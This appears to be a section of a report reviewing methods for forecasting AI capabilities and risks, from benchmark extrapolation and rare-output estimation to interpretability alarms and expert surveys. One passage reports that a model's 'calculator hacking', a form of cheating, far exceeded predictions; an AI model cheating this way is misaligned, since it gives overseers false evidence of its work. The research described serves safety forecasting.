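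An accurate alarm can still come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms that use a language model's internal activity to predict when its output will get stuck in a loop. On a Mistral model, the alarms detected 99% of the loops, but the first alarm typically came after the loop had started. The experiment covered only single outputs, but a method for predicting new abilities can fail in the same way.

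### Extrapolating from earlier models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted scores on three tests for AI agents from the release dates of leading models. They fitted a straight line to the models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's rating to its score on each test.

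To choose a prediction method, researchers compared six methods on 38 existing models, using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. The method they chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the leading models, compared with 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Another method was slightly more accurate, but it required benchmark results that many frontier models lacked.

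They forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, with the best available tools, but only 54% with a simple setup. This 33-point gap is more than three times the method's typical error, so a forecast has to specify how well testers or attackers will elicit the model's ability. The forecasts also gave dates for reaching a high score:

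| Test | Score | Best guess | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), best tools | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (hacking), best tools | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research), simple setup | Level of human experts | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

A company that wanted its filter ready by the early end of the Cybench range would have had to start building it in October 2025, 14 months before the best guess. The range for RE-Bench spans almost eight years, starting six months after the paper came out, so it is little help in choosing a date.

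A correct forecast of a benchmark score can lose its value if the benchmark turns out to be poor. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and at least 59% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had tests that rejected correct solutions.

Pimpale and colleagues' method uses data from real frontier models, so it is closer to practical use than most research on prediction. But a model that scores 90% on Cybench may still be unable to break into a hospital's computer systems. They also checked their methods over periods as short as two months, which gave them little evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts. They fitted almost all of their predictions to models that came before reasoning models, and warned that progress might be faster than they predicted.

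### Fine-tuning small models to anticipate larger ones

Scores can't be extrapolated if every existing model does no better than chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning such models can still provide some information. Fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and with more examples, even weaker models could learn the task.

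They described this relationship with a formula:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the average text-prediction error at which the ability first appears. The researchers estimated k, α and C by fine-tuning copies of a small model saved at different points in its training. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the error at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

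They tested the formula on four benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed. They fitted it using models with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four, but not very far ahead. The last column below converts the extra computation into time, using Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth in effective compute a year:

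| Benchmark | How far ahead, in training computation | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 4.3 times | 4.9 months |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times | 4.6 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 2.8 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 2.2 months |

None of these would give the invented company the six months it needs for its filter. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes decisions may require forecasts much further ahead. They point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but only abilities the smaller models already showed.

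"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" includes a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost always failed. It estimates that a larger model of the same kind would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The researchers had no such model with which to test the forecast.

The method has another problem when the ability is dangerous. To predict when models will be able to design a poison, researchers would have to fine-tune a model on examples of designing poisons, and if this worked, they would have built the dangerous model early. The method may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Fine-tuning a small model to write a convincing email won't reveal when a larger one will be able to run a whole scam.

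### Estimating rare outputs from small samples

A developer may also want to predict what will happen when millions of people use a model that it has tested only a few thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can respond differently to the same prompt. A request for instructions to make a poison might get a refusal 9,999 times and a useful answer once. By measuring these small probabilities, a developer can learn something even from prompts that got only refusals in testing.

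The highest probability of a harmful answer in a set of prompts tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 gets a harmful answer one time in 10^6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 gets one time in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will get a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer could therefore predict from 1,000 tests that a model that seems nearly harmless will cause problems at 100,000 requests.

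Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of prompts could predict the worst result in a much larger set, using prompts that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for this type of forecast, they underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts did not yet include uncertainty ranges.

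The method also depends on the assumption that real requests resemble the test prompts, which is false when a criminal keeps changing his request until it works. It estimates how often an existing model will do something the testers have already thought of, so it can't show what the next model will be able to do.

Later methods need even fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how researchers can alter a model to make harmful answers more common, then correct their estimate for the alteration. They can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the unaltered model, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

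In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI came closer to forecasting for a real release. Its researchers had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations between users and an earlier model, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They fixed their main predictions before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated their software after the release. Overall, the predictions were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half.

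The largest error was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

### Signs inside a model during training

If an ability depends on simpler parts, researchers may be able to see those parts form before the ability appears. Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an example called induction. If "Harry Potter" appears earlier in a text, a model with this ability can predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. One part of the model tracks which word came before each word, and a second part, which forms later, uses this information to find the earlier "Harry" and copy what followed. In a study of 34 models, all those with more than one layer acquired the ability abruptly during training.

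Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the first part as an alarm. He trained 30 small models on an artificial language that differed only in their random starting point. The ability to copy appeared a median of 975 training steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the model's falling prediction error ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

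To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that couldn't learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm didn't go off in any of the 18 such runs in his main experiment and first blind test. This is encouraging, but 18 runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

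Before each blind test, Howe publicly recorded his forecasting rule, which predicted a 300-step window in which the ability would appear. The rule was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetitive text, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. He then found that the rule failed when he halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. The gap between the alarm and the ability more than doubled.

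He replaced the fixed gap with a proportion. The new rule puts the ability's arrival at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. It passed a third blind test in all five runs, but its predictions are less precise. After an alarm at step 5,000, the predicted window runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, more than four times as wide as the original.

In another experiment, Howe designed a language in which keeping track of the previous word was useful in itself, so the first part formed even in models that were blocked from learning induction. The alarm went off falsely in all 10 of these runs. When he also required early signs of copying in the model's answers, the false alarms disappeared.

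Howe had developed his approach on 466 training runs with simpler tasks, such as arithmetic and recognising handwritten digits. These runs showed a delay known as grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. Several methods that looked promising failed:

- An alarm that gave few false warnings under ordinary training stopped giving any useful warning when Howe changed the training method.
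- Thresholds fitted to one kind of task did not work on another.
- A method that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning had largely detected Howe's changes to the training, not the coming ability.
- On one set of tasks, no method gave useful warning while keeping false alarms below 5%.

This evidence is far from frontier AI. The language models in the main experiments had at most two layers, and the ability they learned, copying a repeated word, is harmless. Howe also saw the first part form before the ability in seven series of public models from three families, but these had at most about a billion parameters. He is the preprint's only author, and he kept the record of his predictions in his own public repository instead of with a third party.

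Howe writes that he has not established whether the approach works for frontier models. Researchers knew which part to look for because they had already worked out how induction works, but nobody has a similar account of how a model learns to break into a hospital's network. To measure the false-alarm rate, a company would also have to train several large models that can't learn to hack, and companies usually train their largest model only once.

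### How well people have predicted progress

People can also combine trends with other information, such as what they know about new training methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

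This single result exaggerates the error somewhat. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, so the number solved by at least one model rose by only two.

Experts have underestimated AI progress more than once. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, and by mid-2025 it could check 38 of their forecasts on AI and other subjects. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute found in 2025 that both groups had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks.

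The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

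An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. At the more recent pace of doubling every four months, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The median expert may therefore have given too much weight to the older trend, or expected progress to slow. A developer that relies on expert surveys should prepare for capabilities to arrive well before the median forecast date.

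### The European duty to forecast

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework based mainly on this chapter, with a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

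A tier can correspond more closely to a real danger than a benchmark score does. The company also knows its own training plans, which outside forecasters usually don't. But it has a reason to predict a late date, because an early one would pressure it to pay for safeguards sooner. It could also give a range so wide that it can hardly be wrong, such as 2027 to 2035. Regulators could discourage both by publishing each estimate and later comparing it with what happened.

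### Prediction research may speed up AI

The main ethical objection to this research is that its methods can also help companies build more capable models. Snell and colleagues, for example, used small models to correctly predict which of two sets of training text would give larger models an ability sooner. A developer could use this method to select training data more cheaply, and its models might become dangerous earlier as a result.

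Song and colleagues limit their research agenda to making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, but they include predicting progress in capabilities. Such predictions can serve both goals, which makes the goals hard to separate. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to predict what a large training run will produce, so public research may add little to what they would do anyway.

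The objection that this research could speed up AI applies much less to some methods than to others. Estimating how often a model will give instructions for making a poison does little to help anyone train a more capable model. Funders who share this worry can therefore favour research on predicting specific dangers over research on predicting general performance.

### Forecasts at a trend break

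Forecasts are most likely to fail when progress is about to depart from its trend, which is also when they are most valuable. A method that extrapolates from earlier models can't account for a training technique that none of them used. Howe's results suggest that alarms based on a model's internal parts can have the same weakness, since a change in training stopped one alarm from going off and made another predict the wrong dates.

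Methods that examine the new model itself have a better chance of detecting a break. OpenAI's simulation did best on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed, because it used GPT-5.4's own answers. But these methods leave less time to respond. If an alarm like Howe's worked on a frontier model and a dangerous ability was going to appear on day 90 of training, the company would get its warning around day 76. It could pause training within those two weeks, but it couldn't finish a filter that takes half a year to build.

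Good forecasts could leave a company less prepared for a break in the trend. Song and colleagues expect better measurement of risk to reduce the need for large safety margins. A company that trusted a forecast of slow growth might therefore set its warning threshold closer to the dangerous level, and a new training method could push its models past that level before the safeguards were ready. The company can avoid this by using forecasts to start work on safeguards earlier, while keeping its full margin until the forecasting method has correctly predicted a break.
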